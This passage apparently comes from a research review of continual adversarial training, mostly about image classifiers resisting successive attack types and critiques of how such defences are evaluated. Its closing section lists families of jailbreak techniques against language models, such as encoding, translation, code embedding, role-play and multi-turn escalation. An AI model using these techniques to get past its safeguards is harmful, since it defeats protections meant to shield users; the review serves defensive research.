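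Wang and colleagues measured the trade-off directly by varying the weights in CAS. As they raised the weight of each ℓp attack from 1 to 12 on CIFAR-10, average accuracy against ℓp attacks rose from 50.4% to 53.2%, and average accuracy against the other attacks fell from 53.0% to 49.2%. Every attack stayed in training throughout, so the drop reflects a shift in emphasis, not forgetting of an abandoned attack.

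These experiments provide only limited evidence of robustness. Their results are averages, and a network with a good average over 21 attacks can still have a union accuracy close to zero. Wang and colleagues also say they tested with AutoAttack, but it has no version for snow or wood grain, so the figures for such attacks must come from other, probably weaker searches. On MultiRobustBench, a public benchmark that compares a model's accuracy under many attacks with that of the best defences, CAS beat the listed rival on one of four architectures and came close on the others.

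### A fixed cycle instead of random draws

The fixed cycle uses the same 21 attacks but always in the same order. It came within 0.2 points of SAT on CIFAR-10 and within 0.4 on CIFAR-100, and both differences are within the spread. On SVHN it fell 2.9 points behind, about four times SAT's spread, and its accuracy was lower on the weather and blur attacks as well as on the others.

Wang and colleagues state that the order depends on the weights, but not how long each turn lasts. The length matters because a cycle that changes attack with every batch is a form of batch switching, while one that changes every few epochs would be a series of single switches.

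The set-up rules out turns of an epoch each, since ten epochs would then cover at most ten of the 21 attacks. That would be hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 results, where the fixed cycle averaged 48.5% accuracy on the 18 non-ℓp attacks and SAT averaged 49.0%. With the usual batches of 128, ten epochs contain 3,910 updates. If each attack's share matches its weight, a single pass through all 21 attacks would give each attack with a weight of 1 a turn of about 109 batches, and two passes would give it turns of about 54. SAT and CAS choose an attack for every batch, so one batch per turn would be the most natural design for comparison, but this is a guess.

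The CIFAR results therefore suggest that random order matters little when attacks return often, but they do not show that phases of several epochs are safe. Croce and Hein likewise report that simply alternating between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ every batch works well in training from scratch.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the loss on SVHN occurs because the network overfits to the repeated sequence. Forgetting within each cycle is another possibility, particularly if the turns were long. The two causes would leave different patterns in the finished network. If forgetting is responsible, accuracy should have dropped most for the attacks used least recently, and starting the cycle at a different attack should change which ones lose the most accuracy.

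## Sequences of four attack types

In the batch-switching experiments, the trainer knew every attack from the start. A defender whose model is already in use may learn of attacks one at a time, and must then add resistance to each new attack without losing resistance to earlier ones.

### Continual adaptive robustness

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this problem continual adaptive robustness. The defender keeps a list of known attack types, which grows whenever a research group publishes a new attack or the company's own security team discovers one. At time t, the defender's model $h_t$ has a union loss $L(h_t, t)$, which is the average over images of the loss under the worst attack on the list. The defender succeeds if, at all times,

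$$L(h_t, t) \le \begin{cases} \delta_{\text{unknown}} & \text{if an attack joined the list less than } \Delta t \text{ ago} \\ \delta_{\text{known}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here Δt is a grace period for updating the model, and $\delta_{\text{known}}$ is the stricter of the two limits.

Suppose the limits are error rates of 90% and 70%, and the grace period is five hours. When a new attack is added to the list, the current model must classify at least 10% of images correctly under every listed attack, including the new one. Five hours later, an updated model must classify at least 30% correctly. The definition therefore favors defenses that can be updated quickly and whose models already have some resistance to attacks absent from their training.

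The 2024 paper also describes a harder problem, adversarial resilience, in which the defender sees only the altered inputs that reach the deployed model. These inputs are unlabeled, and an attacker could use them to corrupt the next update. In continual adaptive robustness, the defender knows how each listed attack works and can run it on the training images at any time, so replay is always possible. The open questions are how many resources it requires and how well it works.

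### Training only on the newest attack

Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs against ℓ2 attacks. They then introduced StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor in turn, fine-tuning for ten epochs each time at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the initial rate. The table shows results, in percent, for the network fine-tuned only on the newest attack.

| After training on | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Average of all four | Union of known attacks |
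|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 36.28 | 69.70 |
| StAdv | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 37.00 | 41.05 |
| ℓ∞ | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 46.70 | 7.95 |
| ReColor | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 42.26 | 2.49 |

Ten epochs of training on StAdv cut ℓ2 accuracy by 24 points. The ℓ∞ phase fully restored ℓ2 accuracy but cut StAdv accuracy by 43 points, and the ReColor phase removed most of the StAdv accuracy that remained. Average accuracy over the four attacks ended six points higher than it began, so a tester who ignored union accuracy would see progress.

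Networks of the same design trained on a single attack provide a baseline for how much robustness remained from each phase. One trained only on StAdv had 5.48% accuracy against ℓ2, so most of the 45.45% after the StAdv phase was left over from the ℓ2 phase. The network had kept about 62% of its lead over the StAdv-only network. StAdv robustness lasted far less well. Two networks trained only on ℓ∞ had 6% and 15% accuracy against StAdv, so the 11.17% after the ℓ∞ phase is not clear evidence that any robustness remained from the StAdv phase.

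The type of attack may not fully explain this difference, because the ℓ2 phase lasted ten times as long as the StAdv phase. A sequence that began with 100 epochs of StAdv would help separate the effect of attack type from that of training length.

### Recovery through a related attack

The ℓ2 recovery is larger than transfer from ℓ∞ training would produce. A network trained only on ℓ∞ for 100 epochs reached 59.5% against ℓ2, 11 points less than the network in the sequence reached after ten epochs. Dai and colleagues also ran the sequence ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor, ℓ2, in which training on ℓ2 restored robustness to ℓ∞.

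| Old attack | Accuracy at the start (%) | Before the related attack (%) | After the related attack (%) | Trained only on the related attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, then recovery through ℓ∞ | 69.7 | 45.5 | 70.5 | 59.5 |
| ℓ∞, then recovery through ℓ2 | 51.4 | 25.3 | 44.9 | 28.4 |

The second row is stronger evidence that the first phase had a lasting effect. After the final ℓ2 phase, the network was about as accurate against ℓ2 as one trained only on ℓ2 (67.6% and 69.7%), but it was 16.5 points more accurate against ℓ∞. In the first row, the network was more accurate against ℓ2 than the ℓ∞-only network but ten points less accurate against ℓ∞, so part of its ℓ2 advantage could be due to a shorter ℓ∞ phase.

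A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning on StAdv or ReColor disrupts the features that resist ℓp attacks without erasing them, and training on any ℓp attack makes them effective again. A direct test would be to give a network trained only on StAdv the same ten epochs of ℓ∞ training. If it also reached 70% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, the first phase would not be needed to explain the recovery.

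Forgetting measured just after a switch can therefore overstate the lasting loss. A defender with little time for replay might also do best to use it on attacks that aren't similar to any later attack in the sequence. Here that attack is StAdv. Robustness to it recovered only from 12.8% to 18.1% during the final ℓ2 phase of the second sequence.

### Replaying the earlier attacks

Dai and colleagues tested two forms of replay. Worst-case replay trains on the most harmful known attack for each image, as in MAX. Sampled replay draws one known attack per batch using E-AT's error-weighted rule.

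After the StAdv phase, accuracy against ℓ2 was 57.88% with sampled replay and 45.45% with training on StAdv alone. Replay therefore prevented about half of the 24-point loss in ℓ2 accuracy, while accuracy against StAdv was almost the same (54.27% with replay and 54.50% without).

In the next phase, replay caused a larger drop in accuracy against the current attack, ℓ∞. That accuracy was 41.63% when the network trained on ℓ∞ alone, 36.90% with worst-case replay and 33.38% with sampled replay. But accuracy against StAdv was 56.68% with worst-case replay and 48.07% with sampled replay, compared with 11.17% without replay.

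At the end of the sequence, union accuracy was 36.02% with worst-case replay and 29.44% with sampled replay. Most of the difference comes from StAdv, against which accuracy was 57.53% with worst-case replay and 44.81% with sampled replay.

### ALR: penalizing movement in the outputs

Replay prevents forgetting by bringing back the old attacks. Dai and colleagues also tried to make the network less sensitive to attacks in general, using a penalty they call adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR). It follows from their bound based on how far attacks move the logits. The new training loss is

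$$L_{\text{reg}} = L + \frac{\lambda}{m}\,\big(d_A(x_1) + \dots + d_A(x_m)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $m$ is the number of images and, as in the bound, $d_A(x_i)$ is the greatest distance that the current attack $A$ can move the logits of image $x_i$. The "ℓ2" in the name refers to the distance between the network's outputs, so ALR works with any attack type. To save time, the trainer searches for the greatest distance with a single step.

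Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and an attack moves the logits from (8, 1, 0) to (5, 2, 1). The network still classifies the image correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of only 0.07, so ordinary adversarial training would hardly change the weights. But the logits have moved by √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3. With λ = 0.5, ALR adds 1.66 to the loss, which trains the network to change its logits less under the attack. RAMP's penalty compares predictions under two attacks, but ALR needs only one, so it can be used before the defender knows of a second.

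This early start had the largest effect on CIFAR-10. Adding ALR with λ = 1 to the initial ℓ2 training left ℓ2 accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy against attacks absent from training rose from 2.08% to 48.23% for StAdv, from 44.94% to 65.46% for ReColor and from 28.41% to 34.00% for ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ gain is the most reliable because AutoAttack does not cover StAdv or ReColor. The StAdv gain also depends heavily on λ. In a separate experiment with λ = 0.5, StAdv accuracy was only 17.44%.

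The next table gives union accuracy (%) over the attacks known at each stage, and the total time for the three updates. The runs with ALR used it in both initial training and fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning method | After StAdv | After ℓ∞ | After ReColor | Hours for updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| newest attack only | 41.05 | 7.95 | 2.49 | 7.46 |
| newest attack only, with ALR | 55.04 | 36.66 | 19.20 | 10.74 |
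| sampled replay | 48.13 | 28.96 | 29.44 | 7.01 |
| sampled replay, with ALR | 55.83 | 35.68 | 34.92 | 9.69 |
| worst-case replay | 51.32 | 35.18 | 36.02 | 18.07 |

For the first two updates, ALR without replay was about as good as ALR with sampled replay. ALR reduced the loss of ℓ2 accuracy during the StAdv phase from 24.25 points to 7.62. But after ReColor, StAdv accuracy fell to 25.77%, below the 48.23% the network had before training on StAdv. ALR can slow forgetting over several phases, but it is not a substitute for replay. Dai and colleagues do not report worst-case replay with ALR, so it is unclear whether the two would work better together.

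Much of ALR's benefit to the final network may come from the initial training. Before any updates, the regularized network already had 31.27% union accuracy over all four attacks, compared with 1.24% for the ordinary ℓ2 network. Three updates with sampled replay raised this only to 34.92%. The StAdv update cut accuracy against ℓ∞, which the defender was not yet training against, from 34.00% to 15.36%, and the ℓ∞ update later restored it. The last update took more than three hours but raised ReColor accuracy only from 72.16% to 72.35%, and union accuracy fell slightly. A defender could have tested the existing model against ReColor first and skipped the update.

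### Random noise and the timing of the penalty

A version of the penalty that takes less compute replaces the attack with random noise and measures how far the noise moves the logits. Dai and colleagues tested both versions in initial training with 12 attack types: the four in the sequence plus eight visible distortions such as snow, wood grain and JPEG artefacts.

| Penalty in initial training | ℓ2-trained: accuracy on ℓ2 (%) | ℓ2-trained: union of 12 (%) | ℓ∞-trained: accuracy on ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ∞-trained: union of 12 (%) |
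|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.02 | 0.10 | 50.98 | 1.31 |
| ALR | 70.29 | 5.94 | 51.47 | 5.52 |
| uniform noise | 66.66 | 6.23 | 40.59 | 8.36 |
| Gaussian noise | 68.19 | 4.18 | 46.12 | 6.28 |

Noise produced gains similar to or larger than those from ALR, but it lowered accuracy against the attack used in training, by ten points in one case. No network reached 9% union accuracy over the 12 attacks, so regularization alone leaves a model far from broadly robust.

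To isolate the penalty's effect in fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues started from networks trained with ordinary adversarial training. They tested 144 pairs of old and new attacks on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using sampled replay throughout. ALR raised union accuracy for most pairs, by up to 8.66 points, while uniform noise lowered it for many. The researchers suggest that noise reduces robustness to the attacks used in training. This is acceptable when the aim is to prepare for other attacks, but fine-tuning is meant to make the network robust to the attacks it trains on.

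In the same experiments, using ALR during fine-tuning generally improved accuracy against the new attack but did not consistently reduce forgetting of the old one. When the new attack was ℓ∞, ALR often lowered accuracy against the old attack. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The smaller loss of ℓ2 accuracy with ALR in the main sequence may therefore also depend on starting from a regularized network.

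### The cost of updating and of retraining

The total costs below include the initial training. The last three networks trained from scratch on all four attacks together.

| Method | Union accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| sampled replay | 29.44 | 54.41 | 15.69 |
| sampled replay, with ALR | 34.92 | 58.85 | 26.86 |
| worst-case replay | 36.02 | 57.71 | 26.75 |
| random attack per batch, from scratch | 30.76 | 54.27 | 13.15 |
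| AVG, from scratch | 30.39 | 54.50 | 51.55 |
| MAX, from scratch | 37.44 | 54.18 | 61.09 |

Worst-case replay and MAX from scratch share an objective, so comparing them roughly measures what the network loses by being trained on the attacks in sequence. Union accuracy was only 1.4 points lower with replay, and average accuracy was 3.5 points higher. Regularized replay had an even higher average, but none of the networks trained from scratch used ALR, so this does not show that sequential training is better than joint training. Training from scratch with ALR and a random attack per batch would be a fairer comparison.

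Regularized and worst-case replay took almost the same total time, but regularized replay did more of its training before deployment. Regularized replay with ALR took 17.17 hours for initial training and 2.9 to 3.5 hours for each update. Updates with worst-case replay took 4.00, 5.62 and 8.45 hours, because every new attack adds another search on every image. Under the example limits of 10% and 30% accuracy and a five-hour grace period, regularized replay would pass at every stage. Worst-case replay would fail as soon as StAdv appeared, since its starting network had only 2.08% accuracy against StAdv, and its last two updates would exceed the grace period.

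For training from scratch, Dai and colleagues report the time for 100 epochs multiplied by the fraction of training completed at the best epoch, but for fine-tuning they count all ten epochs of each phase. This makes retraining look faster than it would be in practice, because a trainer has to continue past the best epoch to know that it was the best. The scaling probably also explains why the appendix lists MAX at 79 hours with three attacks but under 56 with four.

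The recorded times are also uncertain because the appendix gives 11.15 hours instead of 17.17 for the initial training with ALR. The lower figure would reduce the total for regularized replay to about 21 hours.

Retraining also looks faster because the table counts a single run with all four attacks. A defender who met them one by one would have to retrain after each discovery, which Dai and colleagues estimate would take about 44 hours in total, compared with about 17 for fine-tuning. In their conference slides, they describe each update with their method as more than three times as fast as training from scratch. This holds even against the fastest way of training from scratch, which took about 11 to 12 hours per run. But if all four attacks are known before training starts, using a random attack for each batch is better than unregularized sampled replay, because it gives slightly higher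 union accuracy in less time.

Longer fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the two best replay methods. With 25 epochs per attack, regularized replay reached 36.83% union accuracy in about 23 hours of updates, and worst-case replay reached 36.87% in about 44 hours. Applying ALR to the features just before the final layer gave 37.15% union accuracy after ten epochs per attack, within 0.3 points of training from scratch with MAX, but accuracy on unaltered images was 3.7 points lower than with ordinary ALR.

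### Other orders and datasets

Dai and colleagues ran both sequences on CIFAR-100, using the same network design as on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNette, using a ResNet-18. The table gives final union accuracy (%) over all four attacks after ten epochs of fine-tuning per attack. The sequences that start with ℓ∞ continue with StAdv, ReColor and ℓ2.

| Dataset and first attack | Newest only | Sampled replay | Sampled replay, with ALR | Worst-case replay | MAX from scratch |
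|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.49 | 29.44 | 34.92 | 36.02 | 37.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 15.78 | 37.23 | 38.24 | 41.48 | 37.44 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 1.42 | 10.57 | 8.11 | 14.55 | 18.74 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 9.92 | 15.83 | 15.96 | 18.61 | 19.15 |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 22.55 | 36.31 | 42.62 | 41.40 | 55.31 |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 50.29 | 50.55 | 51.95 | 54.19 | 55.31 |

Starting with ℓ∞ was better for every fine-tuning method on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, it raised union accuracy by 5.5 points for worst-case replay and 7.8 points for sampled replay, more than ALR added in either order. One likely reason is that ℓ∞ is the hardest of the four attacks to resist on this dataset, so it benefits most from the long initial training. Dai and colleagues warned in the 2024 paper that a single fixed sequence could favor one method over another. Testing two of the 24 possible orders is better than testing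 one, but the two also differ in the order of the later attacks, so the effect may not come only from the first attack.

The ℓ∞-first sequence on CIFAR-10 also gives a clear case of avoidable forgetting. After the StAdv phase, the network trained only on StAdv had 31.14% accuracy against ℓ∞ and 55.88% against StAdv. Worst-case replay did better against both attacks, with 44.13% and 57.38%. At least 13 of the 20 points of ℓ∞ accuracy lost without replay could therefore have been kept without reducing StAdv robustness.

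Fine-tuning does worse than retraining with MAX in every case except this sequence. The gap is largest on ImageNette when the sequence starts with ℓ2, where the best fine-tuned network in the table is almost 13 points behind. Even 25 epochs per attack left a gap of more than ten points.

ALR's gains are also less consistent than they appear in the main CIFAR-10 sequence. On CIFAR-100, adding ALR to sampled replay lowered the result by 2.5 points when training started with ℓ2 and made almost no difference when it started with ℓ∞. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of resisting several attacks on CIFAR-100 at all. The initial training may provide a more specific explanation, because with ALR, StAdv accuracy rose only from 4.21% to 6.16% on CIFAR-100, so the updates lacked the strong starting point that the CIFAR-10 network had. Dai and colleagues report no spread over repeated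 runs, and two sets of CIFAR-100 results for the same joint training differ by up to a point. The one-point gain from ALR in the ℓ∞-first CIFAR-10 sequence may therefore be due to chance.

On ImageNette, the network that trained first on ℓ∞ and then only on the newest attack ended at 50.29% union accuracy. It already had 50.32% over the same four attacks after the ℓ∞ phase, so the three phases of fine-tuning brought no net gain. Only replay raised accuracy clearly above that starting point. A sequence of attacks can therefore cause little overall forgetting when the first phase already provides robustness to the later attacks.

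### Work since 2025

A model that stays in use for years may face more than four attack types. Wang and colleagues varied the number of attacks in their CAS experiments on CIFAR-10, starting with the three ℓp attacks and adding semantic attacks in groups of three. As they added groups, average accuracy over all the attacks rose, while ℓp accuracy declined slightly but steadily. Adding the fourth group slightly lowered accuracy on the first, even though the first group's attacks stayed in training. Because they trained on all the attacks in each set jointly, this decline suggests a growing trade-off between attacks. A defender who receives the attacks one by one would face this trade-off in addition to any forgetting.

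Continual adaptive robustness also assumes that the defender notices each new attack and can generate as many examples of it as needed. Dai and colleagues call monitoring for unknown attacks an open problem. *Learning to Verify* (2026) addresses the related task of detecting altered inputs while a model is in use, and cites continual robust training as a way to avoid repeatedly rebuilding a model.

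Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, drop the second assumption and give the defender only a few adversarial examples at each stage. Their method replays artificial features instead of old attacks, drawing them from a mixture of normal distributions that summarizes the features from earlier stages. A second component pushes unaltered images away from the decision boundaries, and a third balances the updates across attacks. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods on both unaltered and attacked images on ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

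## Tests on stored adversarial examples

In the setting of Dai and colleagues, the defender can run every known attack against the latest version of the model. A company that collects attacked images from its users may have the images but not the attacks that produced them. It can train on the images and check that an updated model classifies them correctly, but it cannot run the attacks against that model. Some researchers simulate this situation by generating attacked images once, giving them to the defender one attack at a time, and testing the updated network on other images from the same collection.

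A network can be far more accurate on stored adversarial images than against a recomputed attack, as Mądry and colleagues' network was, so a high score on stored images is weak evidence of robustness. A lower score after an update does not prove that robust accuracy fell, because a fresh attack might already have fooled the network on the same images before the update. The test does show directly whether an update would make the network misclassify known adversarial images again, which matters to a service that receives the same images repeatedly.

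### SSEAT

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, start with a ResNet-18 trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They then train it for 20 epochs on each attack in a series, using 1,000 images per attack. Their method, SSEAT, adds replay and a consistency loss to this sequence. After each stage, it chooses the images to replay as follows:

1. Make several altered copies of each image by changing its colours, slanting it or cutting out a piece.
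2. Classify the copies. The image's uncertainty is the share of copies outside the most common class, so if the network labels seven of ten copies "cat", the uncertainty is 0.3.
3. Sort the images by uncertainty and keep evenly spaced ones until the buffer holds 1,000.

The aim is to keep both typical images, which should have low uncertainty, and images near the boundary between classes. But each selection must choose 1,000 images from the 1,000 already in the buffer and the 1,000 from the latest attack. If every image is equally likely to be kept, the buffer going into the fifth stage holds about 500 images from the fourth attack and only about 60 from the first. Replay with recomputed attacks does not have this limit.

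On the replayed images, SSEAT also adds a consistency loss:

$$\lambda\,\text{JS}\big(f_{t-1}(a_1(x)+\delta_1)\,\|\,f_t(a_2(x)+\delta_2)\big)$$

Here $f_{t-1}$ is the network from the previous stage, $f_t$ is the current one, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are two random alterations of the same image, and each δ is adversarial noise. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal. The old network acts as a teacher, as in AIR. The formula computes the noise against the network being trained, so SSEAT may train on more than the stored adversarial examples, even though its tests are black-box (the attacker cannot see the network under test).

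The table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 after the last stage. SIM, DIM and VNIM are iterative attacks designed to produce examples that fool networks other than the one used to compute them. All five attacks use the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, so the sequence changes the attack algorithm but not the attack type.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | SIM | DIM | VNIM | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
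| PGD adversarial training | 71.61 | 78.04 | 60.56 | 70.38 | 69.46 | 83.01 |
| one attack after another | 68.21 | 72.49 | 73.12 | 71.18 | 73.35 | 60.52 |
| SSEAT | 74.86 | 78.35 | 76.79 | 74.10 | 77.92 | 81.92 |

Plain sequential training shows little sign of catastrophic forgetting of the attacks. If the columns follow the training order, accuracy on the first attack is only five points lower than on the last. SSEAT adds 3 to 7 points on attacked images but 21 on unaltered ones. The plain network lost the most accuracy on its first task, classifying unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, SSEAT's gains were 3 to 6 points on attacked images and 16 on unaltered ones. Either replay or the consistency loss alone brought accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images back to at least 80%.

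The plain network was also 8 to 13 points more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. This could not happen under a complete search, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. In a separate test of SSEAT with 1,000 training images per stage, the difference was similar, with about 92% accuracy on attacked images and 79% on unaltered ones.

One possible explanation is that the stored changes reveal the correct label. An attack computes each change from the image's label and the source network's gradients, so images of the same class may receive similar patterns that another network can learn to recognize. Adding the stored changes to a plain grey image would test this. If the network still predicted the original image's class, it would be inferring the label from the change alone. A recomputed attack would be much harder to exploit this way because it would search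 for changes that mislead the current network.

### Continual Adversarial Defense

A different group built a defence around having very few stored examples. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Adversarial Defense*, which they revised in 2025, leave the deployed network (the target model) unchanged and add a second network, the defence model. Their method, CAD, works like this on CIFAR-10:

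1. Compute PGD images against the target model and train the defence model on them, leaving room among its features for later attacks.
2. When a new attack appears, collect ten attacked images per class and discard any that the defence model already classifies correctly.
3. Add ten outputs to the defence model, one for each class under the new attack. An image of class 3 under the second new attack gets the label 23, and the remainder after dividing by ten gives back the class.
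4. Freeze everything except the classification layer and train that layer for four epochs on the new images and on stored prototypes. A prototype is the average feature vector for one class under one attack.
5. For each image, let a small third network decide how to weight the outputs of the target and defence models.

The prototypes take up about 25 kilobytes per attack. Accuracy on unaltered images is 95.8% with the third network and 55.9% without it, compared with 96.4% for the target model.

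The main forgetting experiment uses nine attacks of four types, including ℓ0 attacks, which limit how many pixels may change. At each stage, the results table gives the average accuracy over all the attacks so far, but not the accuracy on each earlier one. Multiplying the average by the number of attacks gives the sum of their accuracies. If accuracy on the old attacks did not change, the increase in this sum from one stage to the next equals the accuracy on the new attack.

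| Stage | New attack | EWC, average so far (%) | CAD, average so far (%) | CAD on new attack, if old accuracies did not change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PGD (ℓ∞) | 95.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| 1 | SNIM (ℓ∞) | 68.2 | 89.1 | 83.7 |
| 2 | VNIM (ℓ∞) | 67.0 | 90.5 | 93.3 |
| 3 | CW (ℓ2) | 23.7 | 84.1 | 64.9 |
| 4 | DeepFool (ℓ2) | 23.6 | 84.8 | 87.6 |
| 5 | EAD (ℓ1) | 23.7 | 81.1 | 62.6 |
| 6 | EADEN (ℓ1) | 26.9 | 82.1 | 88.1 |
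| 7 | OnePixel (ℓ0) | 25.9 | 82.8 | 87.7 |
| 8 | SparseFool (ℓ0) | 22.2 | 78.2 | 41.4 |

The table shows that EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights, forgot earlier attacks. Its total accuracy, summed across attacks, fell by 106 points after training on CW, so the three earlier attacks must have lost an average of at least 35 points each. CAD's total rose at every stage, so its average could have declined because of forgetting or because of low accuracy on new attacks. In the last stage, CAD might have classified only 41% of SparseFool images correctly and forgotten nothing, or it might have reached 80% on SparseFool and lost about five points on each of the other eight attacks.

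Without CAD, a plain network's error on two of the earlier attacks, PGD and CW, exceeded 50% by the last stage. Long sequences of attacks can therefore cause severe forgetting even on stored images, at least when each new attack comes with only a few examples. CAD limits this forgetting partly because it freezes the network's features after the first stage.

The number of new examples hardly affects CAD's results. In a shorter sequence of four attacks, the final average was 83.4% with one image per class and 85.5% with fifteen. Leaving out the prototypes lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, and not reserving room for later attacks lowered it by 13.5. Much of CAD's performance therefore seems to come from the initial training on PGD images.

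### The same defence against recomputed attacks

CAD's 94.5% accuracy against PGD is far higher than anything adversarial training achieves against a recomputed attack at this limit. This is because the attacks are computed to fool the undefended target model, not the defence model. The PGD images reduce the target model's accuracy to 0.6%.

Wang, Ling and colleagues also ran a white-box version, in which the attacker has access to both networks and recomputes the attack during training and testing. CAD's accuracy against PGD was then 51.7%, 43 points lower than with stored images. This difference is the best available estimate of how much testing on stored images overstates CAD's robustness, although the white-box version also trains the features at every stage and has no limit on new examples.

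The white-box results are also more informative about forgetting. After a switch from PGD to FGSM, CAD had 47.5% accuracy against PGD, compared with 43.0% for AIR. If the first phase ended near 51.7%, CAD lost about four points. When CAD was built on an already robust network, it gained 0.8 to 2.4 points across four attacks, which is modest compared with its lead on stored images.

### Raising the perturbation limit

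Readers can often spot a weak test from the published numbers alone. Raising the perturbation limit gives the attacker more options and removes none. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore advise researchers to check that attacks succeed more often as the limit grows, and that accuracy eventually drops to chance. For example, an ℓ∞ limit of half the pixel range lets an attacker turn every photograph the same grey, so no classifier can tell the photographs apart.

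If attacks succeed less often at a larger perturbation limit, the attack algorithm is probably flawed, as *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) explains. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy over the whole range of limits, because results at a few chosen values can mislead.

| Defence and dataset | Attack | Accuracy at smaller limit | Accuracy at larger limit |
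|---|---|---|---|
| SSEAT, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 78.4% at 8/255 | 76.7% at 32/255 |
| PGD adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 78.0% at 8/255 | 75.5% at 32/255 |
| CAD, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 94.5% at 8/255 | 93.4% at 20/255 |
| CAD, ImageNet-100 | PGD | 83.7% at 4/255 | 82.5% at 16/255 |

All four accuracies fall, so they technically pass the check, but they fall far too little. At 32/255, the attacker can change every pixel value by up to an eighth of the full range in either direction. SSEAT lost only 1.7 to 3.6 points across five attacks, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.9 points. A short search cannot explain the PGD result, since 20 steps of 2/255 can cover the whole distance. Ordinary adversarial training shows the same flat pattern in the same test, which suggests that the test images are the cause, rather than any special strength of SSEAT.

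The check assumes one fixed network, and this comparison does not fully meet that condition. Accuracy on unaltered images changes with the attack limit, so Wang, Ye and colleagues must have trained a new network for each limit. CAD also adapted to each new limit in turn. Both defences could therefore learn the larger changes, which may explain some of the flatness. But training at a larger limit does not normally make a strong attack at that limit almost as easy to resist as one at a smaller limit. Wang, Ling and colleagues interpret the flat results as evidence that CAD does not depend on attack intensity. The fall to 51.7% under white-box attack at 8/255 suggests that the flat results mostly reflect attacks made against a different network from the one tested.

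SSEAT's results were quite different in a later experiment by three of its developers. In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with a sequence of PGD attacks at two perturbation limits. SSEAT's accuracy fell as the attack got stronger, as it should. Against 20-step PGD it was 49.5% at 8/255 and 26.1% at 16/255, and with 50 steps it was lower at both limits.

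Their main comparison on ImageNet is harder to accept. The new method, DDeR, gives each attack its own router, which selects from a shared pool of small add-on modules. Its accuracy was 68.6% against single-step FGSM, 68.5% against AutoAttack and 70.3% on unaltered images. SSEAT did better against AutoAttack (59.4%) than against FGSM (56.8%). Carlini and his co-authors advise checking that iterative attacks beat single-step ones, and AutoAttack should beat FGSM easily if it runs against the network under test. These results look like accuracy on adversarial images computed for a different network.

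### Does the attacker know about the defence?

The CAD paper argues that its grey-box setting is realistic. The attacker knows the target model's architecture and training data but is unaware of the defence, which runs in the cloud. The defender receives examples from web crawlers, security staff and users. Each example may represent a successful attack, so waiting for thousands of them could mean allowing thousands of successful attacks, and storing them all could exhaust memory. The paper also argues that earlier continual defences such as AIR are too inaccurate to deploy. Wang, Wang and Qian similarly consider white-box attacks highly effective but of limited practical use, because they require full knowledge of the model.

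Carlini and colleagues reject the assumption that the attacker is unaware of the defence. They see no justification for studying this threat model and call resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum. A defender may keep some information secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but the secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. CAD's weights may not meet the second condition. Anyone who can submit images to the service can observe its answers, which is enough for a gradient-free attack.

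The grey-box assumption also fits poorly with the reason for continual defence, which is that attackers keep developing new attacks. An attacker whose images stop working after an update has a reason to try others against the updated service, yet in the stored-image tests every new attack still targets the old model. The setting is more convincing for attackers who copy published images or run public code without checking the results.

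Both groups could test the stronger case with Torchattacks, the public library of attack programs they used to generate their images. Saving the network after every stage and testing each copy on both stored and recomputed images would show whether an update makes the network fail on old images again and whether it makes the network easier to attack. CAD's white-box experiments come closest to this, but they cover only four ℓ∞ attacks and the switches between FGSM and PGD, so they do not show how well CAD would resist recomputed attacks when the attack type changes.

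## Experiments on language models trained against successive jailbreaks

Attacks on language models are often jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so developers train against them in rounds. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine such training, but few check whether the model still resists earlier jailbreaks.

### How jailbreaks differ from image attacks

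Jailbreaks have no agreed perturbation set because an attacker may write any text, so researchers group them into families by technique. Some jailbreaks encode the request or translate it into a less common language, some embed it in computer code, and others place it in a role-play story. Attackers can also use a program to search for effective wording, or work up to the request over several turns. These families overlap, and two jailbreaks from the same family can differ greatly in strength.

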